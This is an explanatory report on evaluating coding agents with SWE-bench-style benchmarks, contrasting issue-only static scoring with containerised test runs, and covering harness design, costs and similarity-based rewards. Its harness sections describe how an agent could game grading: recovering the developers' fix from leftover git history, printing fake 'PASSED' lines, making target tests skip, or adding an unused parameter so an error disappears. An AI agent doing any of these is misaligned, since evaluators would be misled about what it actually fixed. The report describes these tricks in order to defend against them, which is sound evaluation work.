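# Lite-mode and full-mode evaluation of coding agents: issue text alone versus patches run against tests

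## What are the two modes, and how do they differ?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads code, edits files and runs commands. Researchers compare coding agents by giving them bug reports from real software projects and counting how many of the bugs they fix. This report calls two ways of running the comparison "lite mode" and "full mode". In lite mode, which is cheaper, the model gets only the text of the bug report, and the evaluator scores its answer without running any code. In full mode, the agent gets the project's code and a computer to work on, and the evaluator then runs the project's tests on the changed code. These names are descriptive labels, not established terms, and the same set-ups appear in the literature under other descriptions.

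### Issues, patches, tests and containers

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss it. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and the history of every change to them. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a post with a title and a description. A developer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposal to change certain files, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. The change is written as a patch, which lists, file by file, the lines to remove (marked with a minus sign) and the lines to add (marked with a plus sign).

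Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this record into a benchmark that a lot of later work builds on. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and filtered them down to 2,294 tasks. Each task pairs the text of an issue with the code as it stood just before the developers fixed the problem. The developers' merged fix is the reference patch, which the model is not given. On average, an issue has 195 words, the code has 438,000 lines, and the reference patch adds or removes about 33 lines, so much of the task is finding where to make the change.

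Software projects also keep tests, which are short programs that call the code and check the results. A fail-to-pass test fails before the reference patch and passes after it, so it checks whether a patch fixes the problem. A pass-to-pass test passes before and after the reference patch, so it catches patches that break something else. The typical SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

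Old code runs only with the right versions of the software it depends on. Evaluators therefore prepare a separate container for each task. A container is an isolated, reproducible environment that holds one version of the repository with its dependencies installed. A program called the harness sets up the container, applies the patch, runs the tests and records the result.

### What the model sees and how the evaluator scores it

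Lite mode and full mode differ in two respects at once, and an evaluator can choose each of them independently. One is the input.

Issue-only prompting gives a model the least input, just the issue text and at most the repository's name. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) used it in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* to ask models for the path of one file that needed changing, without giving them the code, the list of files or any tools.

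A richer prompt adds some of the project's files, which a retrieval program picks before the model starts. Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. In almost half of the tasks, BM25 found none of the files that the reference patch edits, even with room for 27,000 tokens of code. For comparison, they ran an "oracle" setting, in which the prompt contained exactly the files that the reference patch edits. This reveals part of the answer, since an engineer starting on a bug may not know which files will have to change.

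The richest input is the whole repository with tools for searching and editing it, though what the agent is allowed to do varies. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the agent can search the repository from the command line and rewrite any file, but the environment blocks it from installing packages or running tests, so it has to fix the bug without testing its fix.

The other choice is how to score the answer. A static comparison checks it against the reference patch, for instance by testing whether it names the same file or measuring how much of the text matches. A language model can also act as a judge, reading the patch and deciding whether it is correct. Or the evaluator can run the tests. The choice often depends on the time and hardware available. In *BudgetBench*, Rao and Jaggi (2026) wanted to compare ways of managing an agent's memory at five prompt lengths,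 on SWE-bench tasks among others. They replaced the official tests with a patch-similarity score so that all the runs would finish quickly on one workstation, but wrote that a full study should go back to the containerised tests.

Crossing the two choices gives a grid. Some of its cells come from published set-ups and the others are simply possible.

| What the model sees | Static comparison | Model judge | Tests |
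|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text only | **Lite mode**, e.g. the file-path task of Liang and colleagues | Lite mode with a judge in place of the comparison | A patch written blind, then tested |
| Issue text and selected files | The function-rewriting task of Liang and colleagues | A one-shot patch that a judge reads | The first SWE-bench baselines; single-turn mode in the EvalScope toolkit |
| Whole repository with tools | An agent's patch compared with the reference patch | An agent's patch that a judge reads | **Full mode**, e.g. agentic mode in the EvalScope toolkit |

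In lite mode, the agent gets only the issue text, and its answer is scored without running code. This includes answers scored by a judge, since a judge runs no code. In full mode, the agent gets more than the issue text, and its patch is run against tests. Evaluations that combine one feature from each mode are mixed.

EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, offers two modes that differ in how the model produces a patch. According to EvalScope's *SWE-bench* page, single-turn mode sends the model one request containing the issue and some pre-selected code, and the model replies with a patch without using any tools. In agentic mode, the model works through a command line inside a container, for up to 250 steps by default, and the system collects its changes as a patch when the model signals that it has finished. EvalScope runs the tests in a container in both modes. Single-turn mode therefore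 simplifies only the input, so it should not be classed as lite mode even though it uses fewer resources than agentic mode. EvalScope recommends it for quick baselines and for comparing retrieval methods.

The function-rewriting task gives the model real code to work from, but simplifies the scoring by not running what the model writes. Liang and colleagues gave the model the issue and the buggy file, with the functions that the reference patch modifies removed, and measured how closely the text of the model's replacements matched the developers' versions.

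The blind patch in the top right of the grid is an awkward case because a patch has to reproduce enough of the surrounding lines for a program to find where the change belongs, and a model that has never seen the file must guess them. If it guesses a line wrong, the patch could score zero despite containing the right idea. Even with retrieved files in the prompt, Claude 2 produced patches that applied on only 43% of the original SWE-bench tasks.

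### One task in both modes

One SWE-bench task comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Its identifier ends in 10297, the number of the pull request that fixed the issue, not of the issue itself. The library contains a classifier called RidgeClassifierCV, which tries several strengths of a complexity penalty and keeps the one that does best in cross-validation. A user passed the argument store_cv_values=True to keep the intermediate results for each strength, but Python stopped with a TypeError because the classifier did not recognise the argument. According to the notes for scikit-learn's *Version 0.20.4*, the developers had documented the parameter but never implemented it.

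In lite mode, following the procedure of Liang and colleagues, the model receives the repository name, scikit-learn/scikit-learn, and the text of the issue, which includes the error message and a short script that triggers it. The model returns some reasoning and one file path. The evaluator checks only whether that path is identical to a path in the reference patch. In this example, the issue gives a model that knows the library strong clues about the path. The user's script imports linear_model, which is the name of the directory, and the class name contains the word "Ridge", which matched the file's name, ridge.py.

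In full mode the agent receives the same text and also a container with the unfixed version of scikit-learn installed. *SWE-Edit* (2026) prints a typical prompt for this mode, which includes the repository's location, the issue, and an instruction to make minimal changes to non-test files. The prompt also suggests exploring the code, editing it, and then rerunning a script that reproduces the error to confirm that the error is gone. For this task the agent could run the user's script, see the TypeError, open the class and find that its constructor has no store_cv_values argument. scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV* page from before the fix lists six arguments, and the page from after it lists a seventh, store_cv_values=False.

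The agent returns a patch, and the harness runs the tests on the patched code. Scikit-learn's test for this fix is public, and Debian's *test_ridge.py* contains a copy. The test creates the classifier with store_cv_values=True and three penalty strengths, trains it on five data points, and checks that the stored results form an array of size 5 × 1 × 3. It then repeats this with three sets of labels and checks for a size of 5 × 3 × 3. On the old code, the test fails immediately because the constructor doesn't accept store_cv_values.

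An agent could add `store_cv_values` to the constructor and do nothing with it. The user's error message would disappear. Because the patch edits the right file, it would pass the path check and might pass a quick read, but it would fail the test because there are no stored results to measure. The two modes can also disagree in the other direction, when a patch fixes a problem in a different file from the one the developers chose. Such a patch may well pass the tests, but a path comparison would mark it wrong.

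### Resolved rate

Full mode gives each task a verdict of pass or fail, and the score for a benchmark is the average. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*, write it as

$$\text{Resolved rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

where *N* is the number of tasks and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the verdict on task *i*. Under the SWE-bench rules, *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the patch applies and the code then passes every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test, and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit. A patch that passes 50 tests out of 51 scores the same as an empty one, and a test that is missing from the output counts as a failure. An agent that resolves 400 of 500 tasks has a resolved rate of 80%.

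Full-mode scores for the same model on the same tasks and tests can differ by several points depending on the agent's scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and passes its commands to the computer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for the same models under three scaffolds on 642 tasks, with every patch graded in a fresh container. The model Inkling resolved 84.1% of the tasks under one scaffold and 91.6% under another. GLM-5.3's three scores, all between 95% and 97%, differed by less than a point.

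### Why a gap between the corners has no single cause

Suppose a model scores 40% in lite mode and 60% in full mode. It's tempting to credit the extra 20 points to the repository and the tools. But the scoring changed as well, and the two scores on their own can't separate the effects. Write *S* for a score, with the input and the scoring method as subscripts. Then

$$S_{\text{repo, tests}} - S_{\text{issue, static}} = \left(S_{\text{repo, tests}} - S_{\text{issue, tests}}\right) + \left(S_{\text{issue, tests}} - S_{\text{issue, static}}\right)$$

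The left bracket changes only the input, and the right bracket changes only the scoring. Both include the score for a blind patch run against the tests. An evaluator who ran only the lite and full modes doesn't have that score.

Even with a test score for patches written without the repository, we might not be able to isolate the repository's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent scores 40% in lite mode and 60% in full mode, and that patches written without the repository pass the tests 5% of the time. Switching to tests then appears to lower the score by 35 points, and adding the repository appears to raise it by 55. Now suppose that patches written with the repository score 50% on a static comparison. By this route, adding the repository appears to raise the score by 10 points, and switching to tests by another 10. Real scores could show the same pattern, because seeing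 the code may matter far more when a patch has to run than when it only has to resemble the right answer. In that case, no single number describes the repository's effect.

Scores from the two modes are hard to compare because they often count different things. Liang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for up to 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that human reviewers had checked. They also cite a resolved rate above 70% for Claude 4 Opus with tools. The first figure is a share of correct file paths and the second is a share of working fixes from a different model, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

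Comparisons within a single row or column are easier to interpret. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the oracle files instead of the BM25 files, and kept the tests and the one-shot format the same, its resolved rate rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. Both rates are very low by current standards, but the rise comes from the change in input.

### Names that mislead

SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 tasks from the original 2,294, and it is not lite mode because patches are still scored by tests. It saves money by having fewer tasks. The maintainers of SWE-bench removed tasks with issues shorter than 40 words, issues with images or outside links, or fixes that touch more than one file, among others, and then sampled from the rest. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Lite_Agentic* runs all 300 tasks with an agent in a container, which is full mode in every respect. The smaller set is also somewhat easier, at least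 for early models. Claude 2 resolved 3% of it, compared with about 2% of the whole benchmark.

Phrases like "issue only" also need to be read carefully. EvalScope introduces its agentic mode with the words "Only the issue description is provided", and its comparison table lists the input as the problem statement only. This means that nobody has picked out the relevant files in advance, but the agent still has the entire repository in its container. The SWE-bench maintainers likewise write that the system gets the issue text, and in the next sentence that it should modify the codebase.

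In *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents normally search a repository for bugs with no description to guide them, and they edit the source files in place. The "issue reports" condition gives them reports as an extra hint about where to look, so despite its name it is close to the opposite of lite mode. When a paper's label is unclear, it helps to check whether the model could open files.

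## How does full mode run a patch, and what does it cost?

Full mode normally uses two containers for each task. The agent works in the first and produces a patch. The harness then applies the patch in a second, clean container and runs the tests there. Running the agent and running the tests each cost more than a lite-mode prompt. The containers, the limits and the scaffold can all change the score.

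### Building the container

A container starts from an image, a saved copy of a file system with software already installed. SWE-bench uses Docker, a common program for building images and running containers. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, each image has three layers. The base layer holds the operating system and general tools. The environment layer adds the packages the project depends on, and many tasks can share it. The instance layer adds what is specific to one task, mainly the version of the project's code that the task uses.

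Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark evaluations, published the instance script for a task from Django, a web framework. The script downloads the repository with its full history and resets the files to the commit (a saved version of the code) just before the developers merged their fix. It then disconnects the copy from GitHub and installs the project. SWE-bench has 850 Django tasks, which share 12 environment layers.

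Resetting the files can leave the later history, which contains the fix, in place. Epoch AI warned that an agent might recover the fix by checking out a later version tag or searching for commits that no branch points to. In the set-up described on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI removes all history after the date of the issue and gives the container no network access.

The same image may turn out differently if it is built again a year later, because the build scripts generally don't fix the exact version of every package and a later build can install newer ones. If a package is no longer available online, the build fails. Epoch AI built 2,290 of the 2,294 SWE-bench images and published them so that other evaluators could download identical copies.

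### The agent's work

In Epoch AI's current set-up, the agent has a command line, a text editor and a program for applying patches. The model takes one action, sees the output and chooses the next. After each turn, it gets a reminder of how many tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) it has left. It can use 2 million new tokens and 20 million cached ones, which are repeated text the provider has already processed. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit its work as it stands.

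In its prompt, Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the tests, because the harness will use the developers' versions. If a model renames a function and updates the tests to match, the developers' tests will still call the old name and fail, even if the new code is sound.

When the agent finishes, the scaffold compares the files with the starting commit, usually using `git diff`, and saves the differences as the patch. Everything else stays in the agent's container, including any packages the agent installed, so a fix that relies on one of those packages can work there but fail in the clean container.

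### Grading the patch

SWE-bench's *Harness API* page prints the code that does the grading. For each task, the harness goes through these steps:

1. It starts a new container from the task's image and copies the patch into it.
2. It tries to apply the patch with up to four commands. The last one tolerates some mismatch between the patch and the surrounding lines. After a failed attempt, the harness restores the original files before trying again.
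3. It runs a script that adds the developers' tests, which the agent has not seen, and runs them under a time limit.
4. It saves everything the tests print. A parser, which is a small program written for that project's output format, extracts the name and result of each test.
5. It looks up the results of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests and gives the verdict.

For the scikit-learn task, step 3 adds the `store_cv_values` test and runs it with the existing tests.

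Reading results from printed text can lead to mistakes and allows cheating, since a patch can include code that prints its own "PASSED" lines. The harness therefore also checks the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops, with zero meaning success. If the test command's exit code is not zero but the log contains no failures, the harness does not count the run as a pass.

The harness counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure, because otherwise a patch could score as a fix by making all the target tests skip. It does not count a skipped pass-to-pass test as a regression. For some JavaScript projects, the harness counts a test as passed unless the log shows that it failed, so it also checks for evidence that the tests started. Without that check, if the browser failed to launch, the log would show no failures and the patch would get a perfect score.

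Evaluators can also get a wrong verdict by reusing a run's name. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the harness stores results by run name and task. If someone submits a new patch for the same task under the old name, the harness returns the old patch's result.

### Checking a task before using it

A task is useful only if its tests distinguish the broken code from the fixed code. To check this, benchmark builders run the tests on the broken code, then again with the reference patch applied. Comparing the results also produces the two lists of tests that the harness later uses.

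Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) automated this process for 20 programming languages in *SWE-rebench V2*. For each candidate task, they added the developers' tests, ran the project's whole test suite, applied the reference patch and ran the suite again. They kept a task only if it had at least one fail-to-pass test, and 41,349 of 583,809 candidates did. Many candidates failed at environment set-up, where a single attempt by the set-up agent succeeded on only about 20% of repositories.

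Some tests give different results on the same code, for example because they depend on timing or random numbers. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each remaining task three times and dropped it if any test result changed. This removed about 3% of the tasks, reducing the collection from 33,049 to 32,079.

Three runs catch the flakiest tests but miss many that fail less often. Suppose a test fails at random in one run out of ten, even on correct code. The chance that three runs all give the same result is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or about 73%. The task will probably pass the check, and its test will reject one correct patch in ten.

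A task that worked for the benchmark's builders can still fail on someone else's computer. The SWE-bench harness has a mode that grades the reference patches as if a model had written them, and another that runs the tests with no patch. On a working installation, every reference patch should pass and every run without a patch should fail.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its machines. Some of the tests in these tasks need network access, and others need conflicting package versions. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later ran all 500. Leaving out 16 tasks could move a score by up to 3.2 points, but the real effect is probably much smaller. For GPT-5 Mini, Epoch AI calculated a change from 59.9% to 59.8%.

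### Why a task can end unresolved

A resolved rate counts every failure the same way, but the harness keeps enough records to tell different kinds of failure apart. The table lists the categories in SWE-bench's guide with their most likely causes.

| What happened | Where SWE-bench counts it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted no patch | Empty patches | The agent, or a lost connection to the model |
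| The patch did not apply | Errors | The agent, or the scaffold that extracted the patch |
| The image was missing or the container did not start | Errors | Infrastructure |
| The tests ran out of time | Errors | Either: slow code or a slow machine |
| A fail-to-pass test failed | Unresolved | The agent did not fix the problem, unless the test is too strict or unstable |
| A pass-to-pass test failed | Unresolved | The agent broke something, unless the test is unstable |

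"Build failure" can refer to two different problems. One is that Docker cannot build the image, which is not the agent's fault. The other occurs in languages such as C and C++, where the harness has to recompile the code after applying the patch. If a syntax error in the patch stops the compiler, the agent is at fault.

The SWE-bench harness searches the logs for signs of trouble and labels them. It labels running out of memory, losing the network or failing to launch a browser as a likely infrastructure failure. It labels a missing module, an empty test run or a timeout as ambiguous, since either the patch or the environment could be responsible. Even the first label is uncertain, because a badly written patch can use up all the memory. Running the reference patch in the same container is a good check, because if it passes, the environment probably works.

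These labels do not change the score. A task whose container crashed still counts as unresolved, so if 2% of containers crash, even a perfect agent scores 98%. Evaluators who want to measure the agent alone have to rerun those tasks or report them separately.

Anyone reporting a resolution rate needs to say what they divided by. SWE-bench's *Frequently Asked Questions* page defines the rate as a percentage of the tasks submitted, whereas the SWE-bench leaderboard divides by all the tasks in the benchmark. An agent that submits patches for 400 of 500 tasks and resolves 300 would score 75% by the first definition and 60% by the second.

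### Storage, time and money

According to the SWE-bench documentation, keeping every Docker image takes about 2,000 GB. Epoch AI found that the images actually took 684 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a GB), because Docker stores a shared layer only once. Epoch AI then reduced the total to 67 GiB, and the images for SWE-bench Verified from 189 GiB to 30 GiB.

Most of the savings Epoch AI describes came from moving files that many tasks need into layers those tasks share. In the Django example, the instance layer took up 330 MB, of which 291 MB was the project's history, and every Django task had its own copy. Epoch AI moved the download of that history into the environment layer, which shrank the instance layer to 40 MB. It did the same with the typesetting and video software required by some tasks from Matplotlib, a plotting library, and cut their instance layer from 1,900 MB to 110 MB.

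Some evaluators don't start from these smaller images. According to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified*, an open-source version of the benchmark, the first run may take several hours to build images and use about 280 GB of storage. Newer benchmarks can need far more. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* used 731 containers with 2.3 TB of images. It gave each task 8 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and allowed the agent up to 100 minutes.

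Once the images are ready, grading is fairly quick. SWE-bench estimates that a 16-core machine can test patches for the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite in about 15 minutes. Running the agent takes longer. Epoch AI ran all of SWE-bench Verified, including the agents, in 62 to 73 minutes on one machine with 32 cores and 128 GB of memory, using models from late 2024 and early 2025. This was possible partly because its accounts had high rate limits for model requests. Epoch AI also limited each task to 300,000 tokens.

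Each of those runs used 100 to 150 million tokens, or at least 200,000 per task. The average SWE-bench issue is 195 words, or roughly 300 tokens, so a lite-mode answer with a couple of thousand tokens of reasoning would use about a hundredth as many tokens as the agent. The price difference is smaller because most of the agent's tokens were cached, and providers usually charge less for those.

The most recent cost figures, from August 2026, are in *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026), which ran three agents with six models each on 163 new tasks from Python and Java projects. Each task cost $1.59 and took 8.5 minutes on average. At that rate, one pass through a 500-task benchmark would cost about $800 and take 71 hours of agent time, although an evaluator can run many tasks in parallel.

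Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. The model Kimi K3 resolved 49.7% of the tasks with the agent OpenCode at a below-average cost, and 49.1% with Claude Code at an above-average cost.

One pass may not be enough, because an agent can succeed on a task in one run and fail in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choices as predictable as possible. Averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation but quadruples the cost. Running fewer tasks saves money but makes the score noisier.

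Creating new tasks requires additional computing and storage. Badertdinov and colleagues built 583,809 images at an average of 2.71 minutes each, which took about 26,400 hours of computing, or roughly 50 minutes for every task they kept. The finished images occupy 26.36 TiB. Using a model to work out how to install the projects cost only about $1,900 for 21,692 repositories.

### How the set-up moves the score

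On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI changed the scaffold, environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified evaluation and ran key models again. It reported that scores improved "significantly" but gave no figures in its change log. Epoch AI now shows only results from the new version by default, because the old scores are not comparable. The models and issues were the same, so the improvement came from the set-up. Since all three parts changed together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

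Comparisons with developers' own scores suggest roughly how large the effect could be. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's evaluation and 76.3% in OpenAI's. gu-log attributes the difference to the scaffold, but the two evaluations may also have used different tasks, limits or numbers of runs, so the figures alone can't establish the cause. They also don't compare scores before and after the February change. Still, the gap is large enough to reverse a ranking. GPT-5.2 scored 74% in Epoch AI's evaluation, so anyone comparing that with OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.1 would conclude that the older model was better.

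Hardware can also affect the score. ZenML, a machine-learning software company, summarised a February 2026 Anthropic experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Changing only the containers' computing resources moved the score by 6 points. When limits are tight, a brief peak in memory use can crash a container and end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. Some extra memory prevents these failures.

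Evaluators can compare models more evenly by keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. For its Bash Only leaderboard, SWE-bench runs every model with the same minimal agent, whose only tool is a command line, and records changes to the set-up with version numbers. But a model may do better with the tools its developer designed for it, so Epoch AI offers editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats and also publishes some results from the companies' own agents, Claude Code and Codex.

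## How can a patch be scored without running it?

An evaluator who has the reference patch can compare the model's patch with it as text. This needs no container and takes a fraction of a second per task. The loosest static score doesn't use the reference patch and checks only whether the output is a valid diff. Stricter scores measure whether the patch changes the right file, how many of its changed lines match the reference, and how similar the two patches are overall.

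### Format

A diff names each file it changes, and each block of changes, called a hunk, starts with a line giving its position and length. A short program can check this format without the repository. The check catches replies that contain no patch, patches that stop halfway, and hunks whose stated length is wrong. It doesn't catch a patch for a file that doesn't exist, or a patch that does nothing useful.

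An evaluator who has the repository can also try to apply the patch and compile the result. This catches syntax errors and context lines that don't match the file, but not mistakes in logic.

Format checks used to tell models apart. In *SWE-RL* (2025), a Llama 3 model produced well-formed edits on only 12.2% of tasks before any special training. Recent agents rarely fail this way. *EviACT* (2026) examined 200 failed runs of its repair agent and found no patch that was malformed or failed to compile. The agent had not found the right code in 45% of the failures and had made the wrong edit in another 39%. In *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on a programming language for business software, most failed attempts also produced code that compiled, so a format check would have missed most of the failures in both studies.

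### Files and functions

The next check is whether the patch changes the right files. File recall is the share of the reference patch's files that the model's patch also changes, so if the reference patch changes one file, recall is either 0 or 1. It catches patches that edit the wrong part of the project but misses wrong edits in the right file. It also ignores extra files, so a patch that fixes one file and breaks three others can still score 1. Even a correct path may come from the model's memory of the project rather than from working out the bug.

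Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared patches from three agents with the reference patches. On SWE-bench Verified, their counts give these rates:

| Agent | Patches that change all the right files | Patches that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 79.3% | 53.8% |
| SWE-agent | 81.2% | 66.6% |
| Prometheus | 82.9% | 55.2% |

Prometheus has the best file score, but SWE-agent is 11 points ahead of it on the tests. The comparison is imperfect because the counts cover 346 tasks for Prometheus and about 500 for each of the others. On SWE-bench Lite, the agents ranked in the same order on both measures, but the gap between the best and worst was 10 points on files and 30 on tests.

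The file check gives some evidence of whether an individual patch works. When SWE-agent changed all the right files, its patch passed the tests 76% of the time, compared with 28% when it missed one. But 26 patches passed despite missing a file, and 99 failed despite changing all the right ones.

A score can also compare the functions changed by the agent's patch with those changed by the reference patch. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven models. For the five most capable ones, running in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, 65–69% of the failures changed at least half of the reference patch's functions. In five cases the agent wrote a patch identical to the reference and then spoiled it with later edits.

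Function scores depend a lot on how the evaluator computes them. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that only about 15% of failing patches and 30% of working patches on the same benchmark changed all the reference functions. These figures differ from Kim and colleagues' partly because changing all the reference functions is harder than changing at least half of them. The two groups also studied different models, and their programs may extract function names from a patch differently.

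Location scores are more useful for explaining failures the tests have already found. *BC-Bench* uses them to sort failed patches by whether they changed the wrong file, the wrong region of the right file, or the right region in the wrong way. The first group contained 52 failed attempts and the last contained 78. A developer can use this breakdown to decide whether to work on the agent's search or its edits.

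### Changed lines

Majgaonkar and colleagues also checked whether each patch changed the same regions as the reference patch, down to the line. Across the three agents, 789 patches passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 50 matched every region exactly and 89 came within five lines. The other 650, or 82%, missed at least one region, so a score that required a match would reject most working patches.

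Missing a region is very weak evidence that a patch will fail. Patches that missed a region passed the tests 55% of the time, compared with 59% for all patches. An exact match is much better evidence that a patch will pass, since 50 of the 54 patches with one passed, but exact matches are too rare to score a benchmark with.

Line overlap also compares the text of the changed lines, so it detects a patch that changes the right region but writes something different there. However, it also gives a lower score to a correct fix that uses another variable name or splits one line into two. It counts every line equally, so leaving out a comment lowers the score as much as leaving out the condition that fixes the bug.

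### Whole text

Text similarity gives partial credit within a line. *SWE-RL* used difflib, a standard Python tool for comparing sequences, which calculates

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where *M* is the number of characters in the matching stretches and *T* is the total number of characters in the two texts. Identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score 0.

Text similarity can score a wrong line higher than a correct one. Suppose the reference patch contains the line `if count >= limit:` and the model writes `if count > limit:`, which is wrong when the count equals the limit. Similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two lines. All 17 characters in the model's line match, and the reference line has 18, so the similarity is 34/35, or 0.97. If the model instead writes `if not count < limit:`, which means the same as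 the reference for ordinary numbers, only 16 characters match and the combined length is 39, so the similarity falls to 32/39, or 0.82.

Text similarity is good at detecting patches that have little to do with the reference patch but bad at detecting small errors, because a one-character bug barely changes the score of a long patch. The strictest version, which accepts only an exact copy of the reference, rejects nearly all correct patches as well as almost every incorrect one.

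### The BudgetBench pilot

Rao and Jaggi combined two of these measures in the pilot of BudgetBench, their test of ways to manage an agent's memory. They gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 89 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The prompt contained the issue and any hints, which in SWE-bench are comments posted on the issue before the fix. The model saw no code, so it had to write patches for files it had never read. A program took the first diff in each reply and scored it as

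$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{file recall} + 0.6 \times \text{line overlap}$$

The program measures line overlap only in files that both patches change. The table applies the formula to four patches for a task where the reference patch changes ten lines in one file.

| Patch | File recall | Line overlap | Score | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference patch | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
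| Copy that leaves out one essential line | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 | No |
| Right file, no matching line | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Perhaps |
| Correct fix in another file | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | Yes |

The third patch could be nonsense or a good fix that uses different code. The scikit-learn patch that accepts `store_cv_values` and then ignores it would score at least 0.4, and more for any correct constructor lines.

The pilot compared three memory strategies at five prompt limits, and the average scores ranged from 0.177 to 0.191. The model could have averaged 0.19 without solving any tasks, so the score shouldn't be read as the share of tasks solved. If the model named the right file in 42 of the 89 tasks, earning 0.4 each time, and never matched a line, the average would be 42 × 0.4 / 89, or 0.189. With 40 right files, it would be 0.180.

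A model could also get the same average if every patch worked. If it copied the reference patch exactly on 17 tasks and fixed the other 72 bugs in different files from the ones the reference patches change, it would score 17/89, or 0.191, though no one would expect that from such a small model.

The little direct evidence available points to the low end. The original run did not save its patches, so they can't be tested now. Rao and Jaggi generated three new ones for the official SWE-bench harness. They removed one because its structure was invalid, and the other two failed to apply, so none reached the tests.

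The pilot couldn't compare the memory strategies on these tasks either. Most prompts were so short that there was nothing to leave out, and from the 8,000-token limit upwards all three strategies sent the model the same text. At each limit, their scores were the same to three decimal places. Rao and Jaggi call this part of the pilot "a plumbing check for budget enforcement and logging". They say the scores are not SWE-bench accuracy and warn against concluding that memory strategy doesn't matter in software engineering. They also acknowledge that, under the formula, a patch can gain points for touching the right file or line even if it doesn't work. The pilot showed that the software could enforce the limits and record results, but it provided no evidence about how well the model writes code.

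### Patch similarity as a training reward

Static scores have worked better in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called a reward, and the trainer adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Running tests for every attempt takes a lot of compute, and many issues have no working container.

*SWE-RL* avoided both problems by rewarding text similarity to the reference patch. A badly formatted answer got −1, and any other answer got its difflib similarity, between 0 and 1. The researchers then measured the trained model with real tests. Given the right files and one attempt per task, it resolved 34.8% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 5.4% before training.

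Much of that gain probably came from learning the format. A malformed patch can't pass, so the original model could only resolve tasks among the 12.2% where it produced a well-formed edit. It resolved 5.4% of all tasks, which is about 44% of those with a well-formed edit, though these may have been easier than the rest. A fairer baseline is a version of the model trained on worked examples, which resolved 29.6%, about 5 points less than the model trained on similarity.

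*SWE-RL* trained its model with a similarity score, but the final system still depended on running code. It wrote 500 candidate patches per task and used tests to help choose one. This produced the paper's best-known result, 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which is low by current standards.

The researchers also tried a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the reference patch and 0 for anything else. The model almost never produced an exact copy, so the average reward stayed close to zero and gave the model less to learn from than partial credit did. The trained model resolved 29.0%.

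Later projects gave similarity a smaller role. *CWM* (2025), a coding model from Meta, was trained with a reward of 1 for a patch that passed all the hidden tests. A failing patch got 0 if its similarity to the reference was above 0.5, and −1 otherwise. A correct fix therefore always scores higher than a broken near-copy of the reference, however unusual the fix is, whereas in *SWE-RL* the near-copy could score higher.

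NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) went without tests during training, because running large numbers of containers had limited earlier projects to about 10,000 tasks. Its developers compared text similarity with similarity as judged by another language model. They then tested the patches, averaging four runs:

| Reward used in training | Resolved, right files given | Resolved, four retrieved files given |
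|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, with scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Similarity judged by a model | 43.0% | 42.3% |

The developers concluded that text similarity below 0.5 is an unreliable guide, and they chose the model's judgement for their final system. However, the differences between the rewards are small. If these runs varied as much as the ones Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus studied, chance could explain most of those differences, even with four runs averaged. The improvement over the untrained model with retrieved files is harder to attribute to chance.

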